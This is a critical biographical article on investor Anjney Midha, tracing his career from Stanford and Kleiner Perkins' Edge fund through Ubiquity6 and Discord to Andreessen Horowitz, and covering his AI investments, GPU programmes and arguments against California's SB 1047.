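# Anjney Midha: Career from Stanford and Ubiquity6 to Andreessen Horowitz and AMP

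## Stanford and Kleiner Perkins, to 2017

Anjney Midha is an investor and company founder who works in artificial intelligence. He started in venture capital as a Stanford student, investing for the student-run Dorm Room Fund. In late 2013, while still at Stanford, he joined the venture firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers (KPCB), where he started a small fund, KPCB Edge, in 2015. He left in 2017 to build Ubiquity6, a company working on augmented reality, which makes digital objects appear in the real place seen through a phone or headset. Discord, the chat service, bought Ubiquity6 in 2021, and Midha went with it. In July 2023 he joined Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture firm, as a general partner leading its AI investing. Casado (2023) announced the hire for the firm in *Anjney Midha*. In October 2025 Midha told a16z's staff that he was setting up AMP, which pools computing power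 for AI developers, as Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm*. By June 2026 his page on a16z's site, *Anjney Midha*, listed him as a venture partner.

Midha's career matters to AI policy because he has had a stake in companies that AI rules would govern. He invested his own money in Anthropic, joined the boards of the model developers Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, and argued publicly against regulating AI models themselves. Much of the published information about him comes from his employers or from interviews he gave, and the accounts sometimes conflict.

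### Venture capital and GPUs

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, called limited partners, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. The firm's general partners choose the investments and usually share in the profits. A venture partner has a looser role, often part-time, and may also run another business. An angel investor puts their own money into young companies.

Startups sell shares in successive rounds. In the first, called the seed round, investors may have little to judge besides the founders. Series A, Series B and later rounds follow, usually growing in size. The investor who leads a round often gets a seat on the board, which oversees the company's management. In June 2026, a16z listed Midha as holding seven board seats.

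A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires applying the same arithmetic to many pixels at once. Training an AI model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which can also be done in parallel. People in the field call this processing capacity "compute". Young AI companies struggle to get enough of it. Roof called Midha a16z's "chip hunter" and credited him with helping the firm's startups obtain GPUs.

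### Stanford

Midha spent six years at Rishi Valley, a boarding school in India that the philosopher Jiddu Krishnamurti founded, and lived in Singapore before he came to Stanford. He recalled in an interview with Murawczyk (2026) in *The Spinodal Moment* that the most sought-after jobs on campus were at investment banks and consultancies. He wrote for the *Stanford Review*, a student paper, and spent a summer at the bank Lazard.

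As a sophomore he also founded a company to sell software to other businesses. He told Vator in 2015 that looking for seed money was "absolutely the worst experience". The first meeting with an investor took two months to arrange, and the investor cancelled an hour beforehand and offered another date a month later. Investors who did meet the founders told them to drop out of school. The founders did not want to, and they eventually put the company on hold.

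Midha's first recorded work on technology policy was a 2012 Google Policy Fellowship at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Google chose 15 students from more than 1,300 submissions and paired each with an outside organisation for ten weeks of summer work on questions such as privacy, security, free expression and intellectual property (Google, 2012). INKtalks' speaker profile, *Anjney Midha*, describes him as the youngest fellow that year, but Google's announcement gives no ages. The profile also credits him with organising the first Stanford "Cryptofolks" summit, a 2014 meeting on applied cryptography. It seems to be the only source for that event, and he or his firm probably supplied the text.

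The Dorm Room Fund is much better documented. First Round Capital, a venture firm, committed $500,000 to it in 2012. Other firms had already hired students to scout for promising startups on campus, but this fund was new in letting students make the investment decisions, according to Primack (2012) in *Funding the dorm room*. Josh Kopelman of First Round started the fund in Philadelphia with about a dozen University of Pennsylvania students. It then spread to New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and Boston, according to Wharton Magazine. Phin Barnes, also of First Round, brought Midha in because he had been a student founder.

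Accounts of Midha's role at the Dorm Room Fund vary. Kleiner Perkins' *Letter to LPs*, which introduced new staff to the firm's limited partners, says he "founded and managed" the fund. That cannot be true of the fund as a whole, which was Kopelman's. INKtalks calls him a founding managing partner, while The Stanford Daily's *15 Stanford classmates who could be your biggest startup investor* (2014) lists him only as a member of the investment team. He was probably one of the students who set up and ran the Bay Area branch. *Student-run VC Dorm Room Fund spins out from First Round Capital* (Mathews, 2022) reports that the fund became independent in 2022 with $12.5 million from backers including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm Midha would join a year later.

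### The degrees

In February 2014, the Stanford Daily listed Midha's subjects as economics and MCS, the university's abbreviation for mathematical and computational science. He also studied biomedical informatics, which applies computing and statistics to biological and medical data. Casado traces Midha's start in machine learning to research Midha did in that field as a graduate student, but names no paper, laboratory or supervisor, so it is unclear what the research involved. Midha's interest in using AI to predict the end of life may also date from those years. In *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a Latent Space podcast episode of June 2026, the hosts noted that he had been thinking about the subject for fourteen years, or since about 2012.

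It is unclear which degrees Midha finished. Casado wrote that he was a graduate student in bioinformatics "before dropping out to join Kleiner Perkins". In its later biography, a16z wrote that he "pursued his undergraduate and graduate degrees" at Stanford, which leaves open whether he completed them. INKtalks wrote that he pursued "coursework". A business directory page, The Org's *Anjney Midha*, lists a master's degree in bioinformatics.

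Casado's order of events does not fit the reports from the time. Midha was an undergraduate when he met the partner who hired him, according to VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins launches new seed stage effort the Edge Fund*, and Gulf News reported that he was still an undergraduate in 2014, the year after he joined. So he did not leave graduate school to join the firm, though he may have left it later to work there full time. Kleiner Perkins told its limited partners that he had worked on its venture team "while attending Stanford" and "later pursued graduate studies in biomedical informatics". His undergraduate and graduate studies could also have overlapped, since Stanford allows special arrangements in that programme for students enrolled in another degree.

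The best clue about the master's is in the same letter, which says in one sentence that Midha's colleague Ruby Lee "graduated with her masters in computer science" and that Midha "pursued" graduate studies. A firm advertising its new hires to its own investors would hardly have left out a master's degree, so he probably had none by 2015. The Org lists one without a date or source. He probably did earn a bachelor's degree. VentureBeat described him in June 2015 as "just a year out of Stanford", and the introduction to WIRED's *This Startup Makes Augmented Reality Social—and Ubiquitous* says he joined Kleiner "before graduating", which implies that he did graduate. None of this comes from the university. His undergraduate study and some graduate study are well attested, but the master's is unconfirmed.

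### Kleiner Perkins and Magic Leap

Kleiner Perkins, founded in 1972, was an early backer of Amazon, Google and Netscape. Midha came to the firm through Mike Abbott, a general partner there and a former Twitter engineer. Midha told Vator that he approached Abbott about mentoring students at the Dorm Room Fund. According to VentureBeat, they met at office hours Abbott was holding on campus, and Abbott recalled that Midha had a job within two weeks. Midha joined in late 2013 as the firm's youngest partner.

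"Partner" is a broad title in venture capital. In the letter to its investors, Kleiner introduced Midha among its new associate partners. It named seven senior people, including Abbott but not Midha, to the committee overseeing all investment by its venture funds.

Magic Leap, a secretive augmented reality company, is the deal that appears most often in his biographies. It was worth about $2 billion when Kleiner invested in its second funding round in 2014. WIRED credits Midha with having "led the firm's investment", while Gulf News reports that he "helped the firm win the right to invest". A 2015 post announcing Edge says that he worked closely on the deal, as he had on four others. All three could describe the same events, if a student who knew the technology won over the founders and senior partners then approved the money. But the 2015 post, which describes the smallest role, is the earliest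 account and comes from Kleiner's side. By 2017 Magic Leap had a valuation of $4.5 billion and still no product on sale.

### KPCB Edge

Kleiner announced Edge on 16 June 2015. Midha ran it with Lee, who came from Google, and Roneil Rumburg, who had founded the bitcoin payments company Backslash. The firm set aside $4 million for Edge, less than 1 percent of the $450 million in its latest main fund. Fundable's *KPCB Edge* lists the fund's six investment areas: blockchains, virtual reality, digital health, drones, computer vision and mobile marketplaces.

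The typical investment was smaller than the $250,000 given in launch reports such as *Kleiner Perkins Taps Bitcoin Startup Founder for $4 Million Investment Fund* (2015). VentureBeat reported investments of $50,000 to $250,000 across 15 to 20 companies in the first year. Midha told Vator that they ranged from $50,000 to $200,000, with a further $100,000 to $150,000 for some companies that needed it.

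The terms were unusually favorable to founders. Edge invested through an uncapped convertible note, which is a loan that turns into shares when the company next raises money. Such notes often carry a cap, a maximum valuation at which the loan converts, so that the early investor gets cheaper shares if the company has done well. If Edge lent $250,000 without a cap and the next investors valued the company at $10 million, the note would convert into about 2.5 percent of the company, before dilution from the new investment. A $5 million cap would raise that to about 5 percent. Edge also gave up pro rata rights, which let an investor keep its percentage by buying into later rounds, and asked for no extra say in how the company was run.

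Midha defended this by arguing that a seed decision is binary, because the investor either believes in the team or doesn't, and that any price is guesswork when the company may be doing something else in 18 months. That is a fair point about valuation, but it leaves out that a cap compensates the first investor for taking the most risk. Kleiner could afford to forgo that compensation because the sum was so small, and particularly because it had larger funds for later rounds.

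Edge also tried to avoid a known problem with seed investing by big firms. When a firm that backed a startup early declines to invest again, other investors read the refusal as a bad sign. VentureBeat noted that Andreessen Horowitz had run into this. Abbott promised that Edge's three young partners, not Kleiner's senior ones, would make the decisions, so that a later refusal from the main firm would mean less. Edge's partners planned to spend two days a week investing and the rest building software for founders. One app, Office Hours, would eventually let founders reward good advice with a cryptocurrency called Edge Coin. Abbott told VentureBeat that the first version was not about finding deals for Kleiner, but Kleiner told its limited partners that Edge's technology would help it "source and make better investment decisions".

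Midha had been interviewing blockchain startups for a Kleiner podcast before the fund existed, and blockchain was the area he argued for at greatest length. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, without a central record-keeper; bitcoin runs on one. The price of bitcoin had been falling, but Midha said in CoinDesk's *Kleiner Perkins* that the number of developers taking up the technology was a better guide. He compared blockchains to smartphones between 2008 and 2015, when each new capability that developers could use led to new companies, including WhatsApp and Waze. He said blockchains would do something similar through programmable contracts and very small payments, and that users would get faster and cheaper transactions without noticing the ledger. Asked whether this could produce successes on the scale of Amazon, he replied that Edge would not otherwise be focused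 on the area.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because smartphones were selling in huge numbers while those developers were at work. Developers' interest in a technology with few users reflects their expectations as much as its value. Midha partly acknowledged this to Vator, saying that blockchain companies also needed exchanges and reliable programming interfaces before they could build much.

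He said less about virtual reality. He thought the field was so young that few companies had found a model others could copy, and that founders could use "all the help they can get" from a firm with Kleiner's contacts. He judged a field by whether its supporting technology had arrived. He was drawn to bionic contact lenses that might one day replace screens and make virtual reality seamless, but thought bionics needed more time. AR Insider names one virtual reality company, TheWaveVR, among Edge's investments. It also lists Magic Leap, as does Business Insider, but Kleiner made that investment in 2014, before Edge existed.

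Kleiner shut the fund in 2017, about two years after the launch. According to Midha's figures in Gulf News, Edge had backed 13 companies with an average first investment of $125,000. First investments therefore totaled roughly $1.6 million, well short of the $4 million, and Edge had backed fewer companies than the 15 to 20 planned for the first year alone. All three partners left within a few weeks, Abbott announced that he was leaving too, and Kleiner handed seed investing back to its existing partners. There is no record of how the 13 companies fared as a group, so it is impossible to tell whether the founder-friendly terms were profitable.

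Gulf News attributed the closure partly to the size of Kleiner's funds. The firm had raised $1.4 billion the year before, and a small company takes at least as much of an investor's time as a large one but absorbs far less money. Midha had made the same argument to Vator when the fund opened, asking where an investor who writes one cheque for $500,000 and another for $9 million will spend their time. Edge was meant to solve this problem. In 2017, when he was already working on Ubiquity6, Midha said that the departures were not coordinated and that he had always planned to leave after a few years to start his own company.

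## Ubiquity6 and Discord, 2017 to 2023

Midha founded Ubiquity6 in July 2017 with Ankit Kumar, whom he had met when both were undergraduates at Stanford. From what he had seen at Kleiner Perkins, Midha thought the best ideas in augmented reality would take years to work. Kumar, who had been through several startups, thought phones would soon be good enough to show two people the same virtual object in the same spot, to within a few centimetres. The company began as a side project to prove each other wrong, Midha recalled in GamesBeat's *Ubiquity6 launches Display.land app to capture, edit, and share augmented reality spaces*. The work was harder than Kumar had expected, but possible. In their prototype, two people threw virtual basketballs at the same hoop, and each could watch the other's shots through a phone.

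### Making AR shared

The simplest phone AR needs only one phone. Software Engineering Daily's *Ubiquity6*, which introduces an interview with Kumar, gives the example of a shopper who points the camera at an empty room to see how an IKEA couch would look there. Apple's ARKit and Google's ARCore, two developer toolkits, made such apps fairly easy to build. But nobody else could see the couch, and it was usually gone the next time the shopper opened the app. Snapchat's selfie masks were more social only because a friend could watch the recording later. A group that wanted to share a scene on the spot had to wait while everyone downloaded the same app.

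Midha also thought AR was too hard to make. He told AR Insider in 2018 that more than 20 million people made things for the web. To build a shared AR scene, he said, they would have to pick a game engine, learn a new programming language, and master computer vision, networking and servers. Ubiquity6 planned to handle the difficult parts itself. Creators would use ordinary web tools, and users would open a scene from a link.

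To do this, the software first needed a model of the place. *Check out promising free 3D scanning app Display.land* (Thacker, 2020) described how the company's later scanning app made one. The user walked around with the phone while the app recorded video and sensor readings. On an iPhone, dots on the screen marked the points the camera had already captured from several angles.

Those angles matter because photogrammetry, the technique behind the scan, works out distance from how far objects shift between pictures. When a phone moves sideways, a nearby lamp shifts further across the picture than the wall behind it. A doll's house could produce the same images as a real one, so the software also tracked the phone's movement to work out the scale. Ubiquity6's servers used this data to build a 3D model, which took five to ten minutes for a small space and up to a few hours for a large one.

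Ubiquity6 also trained the software to recognise walls, furniture and other things in the model. It gave them basic physical properties, so that a virtual ball would bounce off a real wall without the developer programming the bounce.

The next problem was giving the phones a shared coordinate system. A phone running AR on its own measures from wherever it was when the session started, so "two metres ahead" is a different spot for every user. The usual solution is to compare each camera's image with the stored model to work out where the phone is and which way it is facing. Ubiquity6 said it used machine learning for this step. Once every phone has a position in the same map, the hoop needs only one set of coordinates, and each phone draws it from its own viewpoint. The servers store those coordinates, so the hoop is still there the next day, and they send any changes to everyone present.

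In 2018, the company claimed that a phone using this system could map a room in about 30 seconds, when some alternatives took hours, and that 10,000 users had shared a single space in internal tests. Both claims appear in SiliconANGLE's *Ubiquity6 nabs $10.5M in funding to fill AR’s missing pieces* (2018), and no outsider seems to have checked either. Mapping a room in 30 seconds is plausible for a rough map, but not for the detailed models that later took minutes or hours to process. The 10,000 users were probably simulated, because no room would hold that many people with phones. A simulation would test the servers, but not whether thousands of real phones could determine their positions.

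### From the museum to Display.land

Ubiquity6's first product was an app for finding and opening AR scenes, which it called a "spatial browser". The app came with a Reality Editor for making them. The first public trial was at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art on 9 August 2018, alongside an exhibition of the surrealist painter René Magritte. Ubiquity6 announced that more than a hundred visitors had used their phones to build a virtual world together, containing Magritte's green apple and bowler hat. Midha later put the number at 150.

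He said that the average session lasted 45 minutes and that even 65-year-olds with no interest in games had joined in. He concluded that graphics and points mattered less than he had thought, because "the shared experience itself is the reward". But this was a novelty at a museum for one evening, presumably with company staff on hand to help. It showed that the technology could hold a crowd's attention, but not that people would open the app at home.

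Ubiquity6 had raised $10.5 million in March 2018 in a round led by Index Ventures, with Google's Gradient Ventures and First Round Capital also investing. Five days after the museum event, the company announced another $27 million, a Series B led by Benchmark and Index. Mitch Lasky of Benchmark, a former executive at Disney and two large games companies, joined the board. Kleiner Perkins was also an investor.

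The two rounds add up to $37.5 million, and 20VC's *What Makes The Best Venture Firms Today So Special* (2019) puts the total at over $38 million. A biography on Gold House's site, written while Midha was at Discord, says that Ubiquity6 had "$50M+" behind it. GamesBeat still gave the total as $37.5 million in late 2019, so the company would have had to raise at least $12.5 million more before its sale in June 2021. Existing investors could have lent it money without announcing it. The lower figure is safer, though, because there is no record of such loans and press reports of the sale still put the total at about $38 million.

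Meanwhile, competition was growing as many companies tried to build an "AR cloud", a shared 3D map of the world that would let any device place virtual objects correctly. Next Reality's *Google-Backed Ubiquity6 Raises $27 Million for AR Cloud Platform & Spatial Browser* listed among them the startups 6D.ai and Blue Vision, as well as Niantic, which makes Pokémon GO. Google and Apple were a greater worry for Ubiquity6. Google had launched its own multiplayer tool for Android and iPhones, and Apple was about to add shared and lasting scenes to ARKit. A startup could still offer something easier to use, but it could no longer count on being the only source of those features.

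In November 2019, Ubiquity6, then with 65 employees, released Display.land directly to consumers as a free app for scanning places and sharing the results. Users could decorate a scan with 3D objects and notes, publish it, and follow and comment on other people's scans. Midha was reluctant to call this an AR cloud. In Next Reality's *AR Cloud Startup Ubiquity6 Launches Display.land for 3D Capture via Smartphone Cameras*, he said that other companies kept building technology for engineers, while he wanted a product in 700 million people's hands so they could decide what it was for.

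Display.land also involved little AR, since people mostly viewed the scans on a phone or computer screen, like a 3D tour of a house for sale. AR Insider's *Is Display.land Training Wheels for the AR Cloud* (2019) suggested that this was deliberate. An AR cloud built from users' scans needs people to scan their surroundings with their phones, which few people do by habit, and an app that felt like sharing photos might teach them to do it. The article acknowledged that this was speculation, but Midha had said something similar about Snap's camera glasses, calling cheap sensors a "Trojan horse" for more immersive AR later.

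The app worked if the user was patient. Next Reality's reviewer usually did only the minimum scanning and got inconsistent results, and GamesBeat's scan of a living room had blank patches. The best users got much better results, and one scan of a San Francisco skate park showed every bit of graffiti. The community was friendly but small. The Next Reality reviewer's scan of a weight machine at the gym got 16 views and 12 likes in its first day, and the first compliment came from Midha.

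In early 2020 the company announced Display.land Studio, which would turn the scans into places for games. It ran in a web browser and offered templates, visual programming and the option to write code. A creator could place a virtual hoop in a real park, and people there could throw balls at it using their phones while others joined from a computer or a headset. The company planned to release a test version that spring and make it generally available in the summer, according to Next Reality's *Startup Ubiquity6 Expands 3D Object Social Network into AR Cloud Creation*. The Display.land app did not yet have an AR mode for seeing such objects in place, but one was planned.

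Ubiquity6 withdrew Display.land on 11 August 2020, and users lost access to their data. Its goodbye message mentioned only "new projects". The pandemic probably contributed, since a product about visiting places and playing in crowds had become hard to sell, while video calls were booming. The company's next product, Backyard, combined video chat with party games and no longer required users to scan anything. XR Today's *Discord Buys Out AR Startup Ubiquity6* describes the games as taking place in a shared AR space, but Next Reality describes only a video chat and party-game app.

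Ubiquity6 never seems to have found a way to make much money. In 2018 Midha ruled out advertising because it would put the company at odds with its users, and proposed a marketplace for virtual decorations. A year later the plan was to charge for advanced tools. There is no public record of revenue from either plan.

### The sale to Discord

Discord bought Ubiquity6 on 28 June 2021, going by the date on the announcement from Orrick (2021), the startup's law firm. Neither company disclosed the price. Midha said the team, Backyard and the multiplayer technology would become part of Discord. Backyard had shut down two days before the purchase.

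Midha's later biographies make the sale to Discord sound like the natural end to a success, but the published usage figures are much smaller than the ones they give. Gold House's biography says that he led the company "from founding to serving millions of users globally", and his a16z biography also mentions millions of users. Display.land's users had made a little over 92,000 scans by early 2020. Many people would have looked at scans without making any, but reaching two million users would still take more than 20 different viewers per scan. Backyard could have added more users, but the company published no figures for it. a16z's *How Discord Became a Developer Platform* (2024) says that Midha "merged" his company with Discord, although Discord bought the startup just after it had closed its last product.

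Adebajo was blunter in *Discord Acquires Ubiquity6, Takes Over Backyard and Other Apps*, writing that the company had been dropping products for months because too few people wanted them. That fits the order of events but doesn't prove that Discord rescued a company about to run out of money, though this is possible. If each of the 65 employees cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, the payroll would have been $13 million a year, and $37.5 million would have lasted about three years. The company raised most of its money in August 2018 and sold itself a little under three years later. This estimate is rough because the company had fewer staff at the start and may have cut some later.

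The investors' return depended on the sale price. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take their money back before founders and employees get anything. A price below about $37.5 million could have left Midha and Kumar with little for their shares, while a much higher price could have made everyone money despite the failed products. Discord most likely wanted the team and its multiplayer technology and had little use for the AR.

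Other AR cloud startups were also acquired. Lyft bought Blue Vision in 2018, within months of its $14.5 million funding round, and Niantic bought 6D.ai in 2020 and used its work in an AR platform of its own. Next Reality reported in *AR Cloud Startup Ubiquity6 Gobbled Up by Discord* that only YouAR was still independent among the group that had appeared in 2018, and concluded that the idea had been too big for startups. Ubiquity6 lasted longer than Blue Vision and raised more than twice as much, but Discord had less interest in AR than Lyft or Niantic did.

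### Discord's developer platform

Discord began in 2015 as a chat service for people playing video games. Its communities, called servers, have text and voice channels, and server owners can add apps written by outside developers. These apps were already popular when Midha arrived. By late 2022 more than 500,000 were in use, and over 30 percent of active servers relied on them to run games, keep order or talk to members. But the apps were hard to find, and developers had no way to sell them inside Discord.

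Midha became Discord's vice president of platform ecosystem, in charge of its products for developers. His a16z biography says that he set up the company's first dedicated organisation for this work. He explained the strategy in *Why Discord Is Betting Big on Devs With Anjney Midha* (Lines, December 2022). Discord had 150 million monthly users, whose interests went well beyond gaming to include trading sneakers and discussing open-source software. No central team could build what each of those groups needed, he said, so Discord should let outside developers do it.

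Discord released most of what his group is known for in October 2022. It launched an App Directory, where people running servers could find apps without going to other websites, and let a small group of developers sell premium features. It also set aside $5 million for developers and startups. All of this was part of Midha's job, though the announcement doesn't mention him or Ubiquity6.

The same announcement introduced Activities, which let people in a voice channel play games or watch videos together. Activities looks a lot like Backyard, and when Backyard closed, Midha said that its "platform, games and activities" had found a new home at Discord. Discord instead traced Activities to its own research, which found that 85 percent of the users it surveyed regularly played games with friends over Discord, mainly to bond with them. Discord said it then built some simple games to test the idea.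 Both accounts could be true, and Activities is the most likely place for any of Ubiquity6's work to have survived.

### Midjourney

Midjourney, an image generator from a small lab of the same name, was the best-known app on Discord in these years. David Holz, who had founded the hand-tracking company Leap Motion, started the lab in 2021. It showed a private demo that September and had released its generator as a Discord app by February 2022, according to Contrary Research. A user typed "/imagine" and a description, and the app posted pictures in the channel, with buttons for refining them.

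Running Midjourney's image generator in a chat room made people better at using it, because beginners could see other members' descriptions and results and copy what worked. The app also tagged users when their pictures were ready, which brought back those who had stopped watching the chat. At one point each paying subscriber could invite five friends. The server opened to everyone in July 2022 and soon hit Discord's limit of one million members. By March 2023 it had more than 13 million and was the largest on Discord. TIME (2025) reported that Midjourney became profitable within a year without taking money from investors.

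Midha's a16z biography says that he "launched" Discord's partnership with Midjourney and helped Midjourney become one of the world's fastest-growing generative AI businesses. Casado made much the same claim when a16z hired Midha. But Discord's own case study credits Holz with choosing the platform, after his team tested where its users would rather be and found that AI enthusiasts preferred Discord. Discord contributed by raising the limit on server size, which took serious engineering, and by giving Midjourney early access to features for welcoming and moderating members.

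The case study doesn't mention Midha, but it names no other Discord employee either, so the omission means little. He joined eight months before the app's release and ran the group that dealt with developers, so he may well have arranged the support. The Information also reported on an agreement between the companies in *Discord’s Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue*, so a biography isn't the only evidence of the partnership. But Midjourney had a product people wanted and picked Discord for its own reasons. Midha probably helped Midjourney cope with its growth, but the only evidence that he caused that growth is a16z's claim.

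Midha presented Discord's wider push into AI, so his part in it is easier to confirm. In March 2023 Discord (2023) announced that Clyde, its built-in helper, would use OpenAI's technology to hold conversations. AI would also flag messages that broke a server's rules and summarise discussions that people had missed. More than 30 million people a month were using AI apps on Discord, and over 10 percent of new users were joining for AI communities. Part of the $5 million fund would go to an incubator offering AI developers grants, advice and credits for cloud computing.

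SiliconANGLE (2023) attributed a line from that announcement to Midha, so he probably wrote it. At the press event, he called Discord "the home for AI experiences with friends" (Daily Dot, *Discord announces ChatGPT AI features*). By then he was also investing his own money in AI companies, and four months later a16z hired him as a full-time AI investor.

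## General partner at Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 to 2025

Andreessen Horowitz announced Midha's hire on 25 July 2023. Casado, a general partner there, wrote that the firm's investors kept meeting ambitious AI founders who had already talked to Midha and spoke well of him. The firm had known him since 2018, when he was running Ubiquity6. In Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz doubles down on AI with new general partner*, Casado also praised Midha's mix of founding, investing and technical experience.

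Other venture firms, including Mayfield and Salesforce Ventures, had already set up AI programmes. a16z had separate funds for cryptocurrency and biotech but created none for AI, which Casado compared to the internet. The firm had raised nearly $8 billion since 2021, and Axios expected some of it to go to companies that train their own large models. Those companies need far more money than Midha could supply himself. Signal, an investor database, lists his usual personal cheque as $25,000.

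### Personal investments and Anthropic

a16z's biography of Midha lists six of his personal investments. Besides Anthropic, they are ElevenLabs (synthetic voices), Luma AI (3D scenes and video), Ideogram (images), Infinitus AI (automated phone calls for healthcare) and Mashgin (checkout machines that recognise products by sight). Anthropic became by far the most valuable, reaching $380 billion by May 2026.

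Accounts differ on how early Midha invested in Anthropic. The Information calls him "an early personal investor", while 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) calls him a founding investor. There is no good evidence for the strongest claim, that he wrote Anthropic's first cheque.

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, a Series A of $124 million, on 28 May 2021, when Midha was still running Ubiquity6. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The announcement lists four other investors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, followed by "and others". Midha may have been one of the others. He may also have invested a small sum before the round, as angel investors often do, but no public record shows it.

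Midha said he introduced Anthropic's founders to 22 venture capitalists and 21 said no, according to *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the 20VC interview. Most of them asked what GPT-3 was, although the founders had made their reputation with that OpenAI language model. The founders had hoped to raise $500 million and settled for a "seed" round of $100 million.

The rejections are plausible. Anthropic had no product or revenue in 2021, and its president, Daniela Amodei, recalled in QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) that few investors then found AI exciting. But the summary conflates several funding rounds, and its "seed" round was probably the Series A. It credits that round partly to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who according to Anthropic led the later Series B. The summary also includes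 Amazon's $4 billion, which Amazon did not commit until 2023.

The $300 million in the interview's title can't be his first investment either, since it is more than twice the whole Series A. "Early personal investor" is the safest description. Casado's claim that Midha was at the top of the founders' "call list" could also be true, because they may have wanted his contacts more than his money.

### Mistral AI and the other boards

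Mistral AI is a Paris company that Arthur Mensch founded in 2023 with two former Meta researchers. It makes language models and sells access to them, and it has released many as open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour.

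a16z led Mistral's Series A in December 2023. Signal puts the round at $410 million and the company's total funding at $530 million. Midha joined the board that year. He still held the seat in June 2026, by which time he had become a venture partner.

He joined the boards of six other companies that a16z invested in. One was Periodic Labs, which uses AI to search for new materials. For the other five, the table lists funding rounds that a16z took part in, two for Luma AI and one for each of the rest.

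| Company | Business | Round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | Models that generate 3D scenes and video | Series B, $43 million, then $90 million | January and December 2024 |
| Black Forest Labs | Image-generating models, some of them open-weight | Seed, $31 million | August 2024 |
| Sesame | Voice assistants for natural conversation | Series A | February 2025 |
| LMArena | Rankings of AI models from users' blind votes | Seed, $100 million | May 2025 |
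| OpenRouter | A single interface to many companies' models | Seed and Series A, $40 million together | June 2025 |

Midha had put his own money into Luma AI before a16z hired him. Tech.eu's funding database also lists him as an angel investor alongside a16z in Black Forest Labs' €258 million Series B in December 2025, which came after a16z's first investment in the company.

Some of these companies had business with one another. LMArena ranks models from Mistral and Black Forest Labs, so Midha was helping to oversee both the ranking service and companies that wanted to do well on it. OpenRouter sends customers to models from Mistral and its rivals. Venture investors often have overlapping interests like these, and there is no sign that he influenced a ranking. But the overlap is more awkward than usual because developers use LMArena's scores in their advertising.

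### Getting GPUs

In 2023, even startups with money had trouble getting GPUs, because cloud companies preferred customers who would commit to thousands of chips for years, and a startup might want a few hundred for a few months. A venture firm could sign the large contract and divide the chips among its companies. Midha had been helping founders find compute before a16z hired him, and he then did the same for the firm's startups.

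a16z called its programme Oxygen. *The Compute Kingmaker* (2025), an unsigned analysis, puts it at more than 20,000 GPUs, a figure that needs better confirmation. If it's right, the pool was large enough to train a leading model of the time. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip in 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. Twenty thousand of them would take about five months to do 10^26 operations, the number that California would soon try to write into law.

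Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, said that only a small group of its startups needed huge contracts, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, according to Mascarenhas (2025), in *Ben Horowitz Hires His ‘Jensen’; Vercel Starts a Venture Fund*. Many others still needed help getting chips. Offering that help also gave founders a reason to choose a16z over an investor who brought only money.

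### The case for national AI

Midha argued that countries should have their own AI models and computing centres, which the industry calls "sovereign AI". Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a warrant or other legal order can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even data stored in Europe. Midha concluded from this that European armed forces and critical industries couldn't safely run sensitive work on American-managed systems. His examples, according to Podcast Digest, included ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and the French shipping group CMA CGM. They would need local computing centres and a model they could run there, which is what Mistral sells.

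He thought Europe might have to invest ten times as much in compute to become independent, according to Video Highlight's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, another summary of the interview. As a sign that governments agreed, he pointed to French president Emmanuel Macron and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang joining Mensch in Paris to present plans for a gigawatt computing facility.

The legal point is sound, but he overstated its scope. The CLOUD Act does not give American officials continuous access to every system that a US company runs, and a provider can challenge an order in court. A defence ministry might still find the possibility of access unacceptable. Mistral also offers only partial independence, because its computing centres depend on Nvidia's chips and Washington can restrict their export. Midha made the case in public alongside Huang and Mensch, and all three stood to gain if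 governments agreed.

### The argument against SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Midha attacked it two weeks later on a16z's podcast. *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) introduced the episode with a call to read the bill and spread the word. The firm published an edited transcript on 19 June.

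The bill required a developer to write a safety policy, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The developer also had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. California's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules.

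In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued for "zero liability at the model layer". He thought that if someone used a model to commit fraud, the law should punish that person, not the developer. He compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that the driver had modified. He wanted lawmakers to target misuse instead of models, to put AI security before AI safety, and to speed up open-source development.

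He used "security" to mean defending against people who use AI for familiar attacks, such as fraudulent emails and deepfakes. He thought the government should pay for defensive AI because attacks were getting faster and larger. He used "safety" for fears that models would cause catastrophes on their own, which he called "largely science fiction and theoretical". He thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and build weapons of mass destruction.

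His plan depends on having a malicious user to punish, and on the police finding that person before the damage is done. The developer is usually better placed to test a model before release. But a developer who has published a model's weights cannot see what people do with it, so liability for other people's changes would fall hardest on open-weight models.

### Would the threshold have spread?

The amended bill applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications) in total and cost more than $100 million. Midha argued that the compute threshold "would quickly expand" and soon catch small developers. Algorithms were improving, he said, and models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would match the best models of 2024.

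That doesn't follow. If a better algorithm lets a startup match a 10^26-operation model using only 10^25 operations, the startup's model is at a tenth of the bill's threshold, so the bill does not apply. Better algorithms would have let more capable models escape the bill, which is a concern for people who wanted it to be strict.

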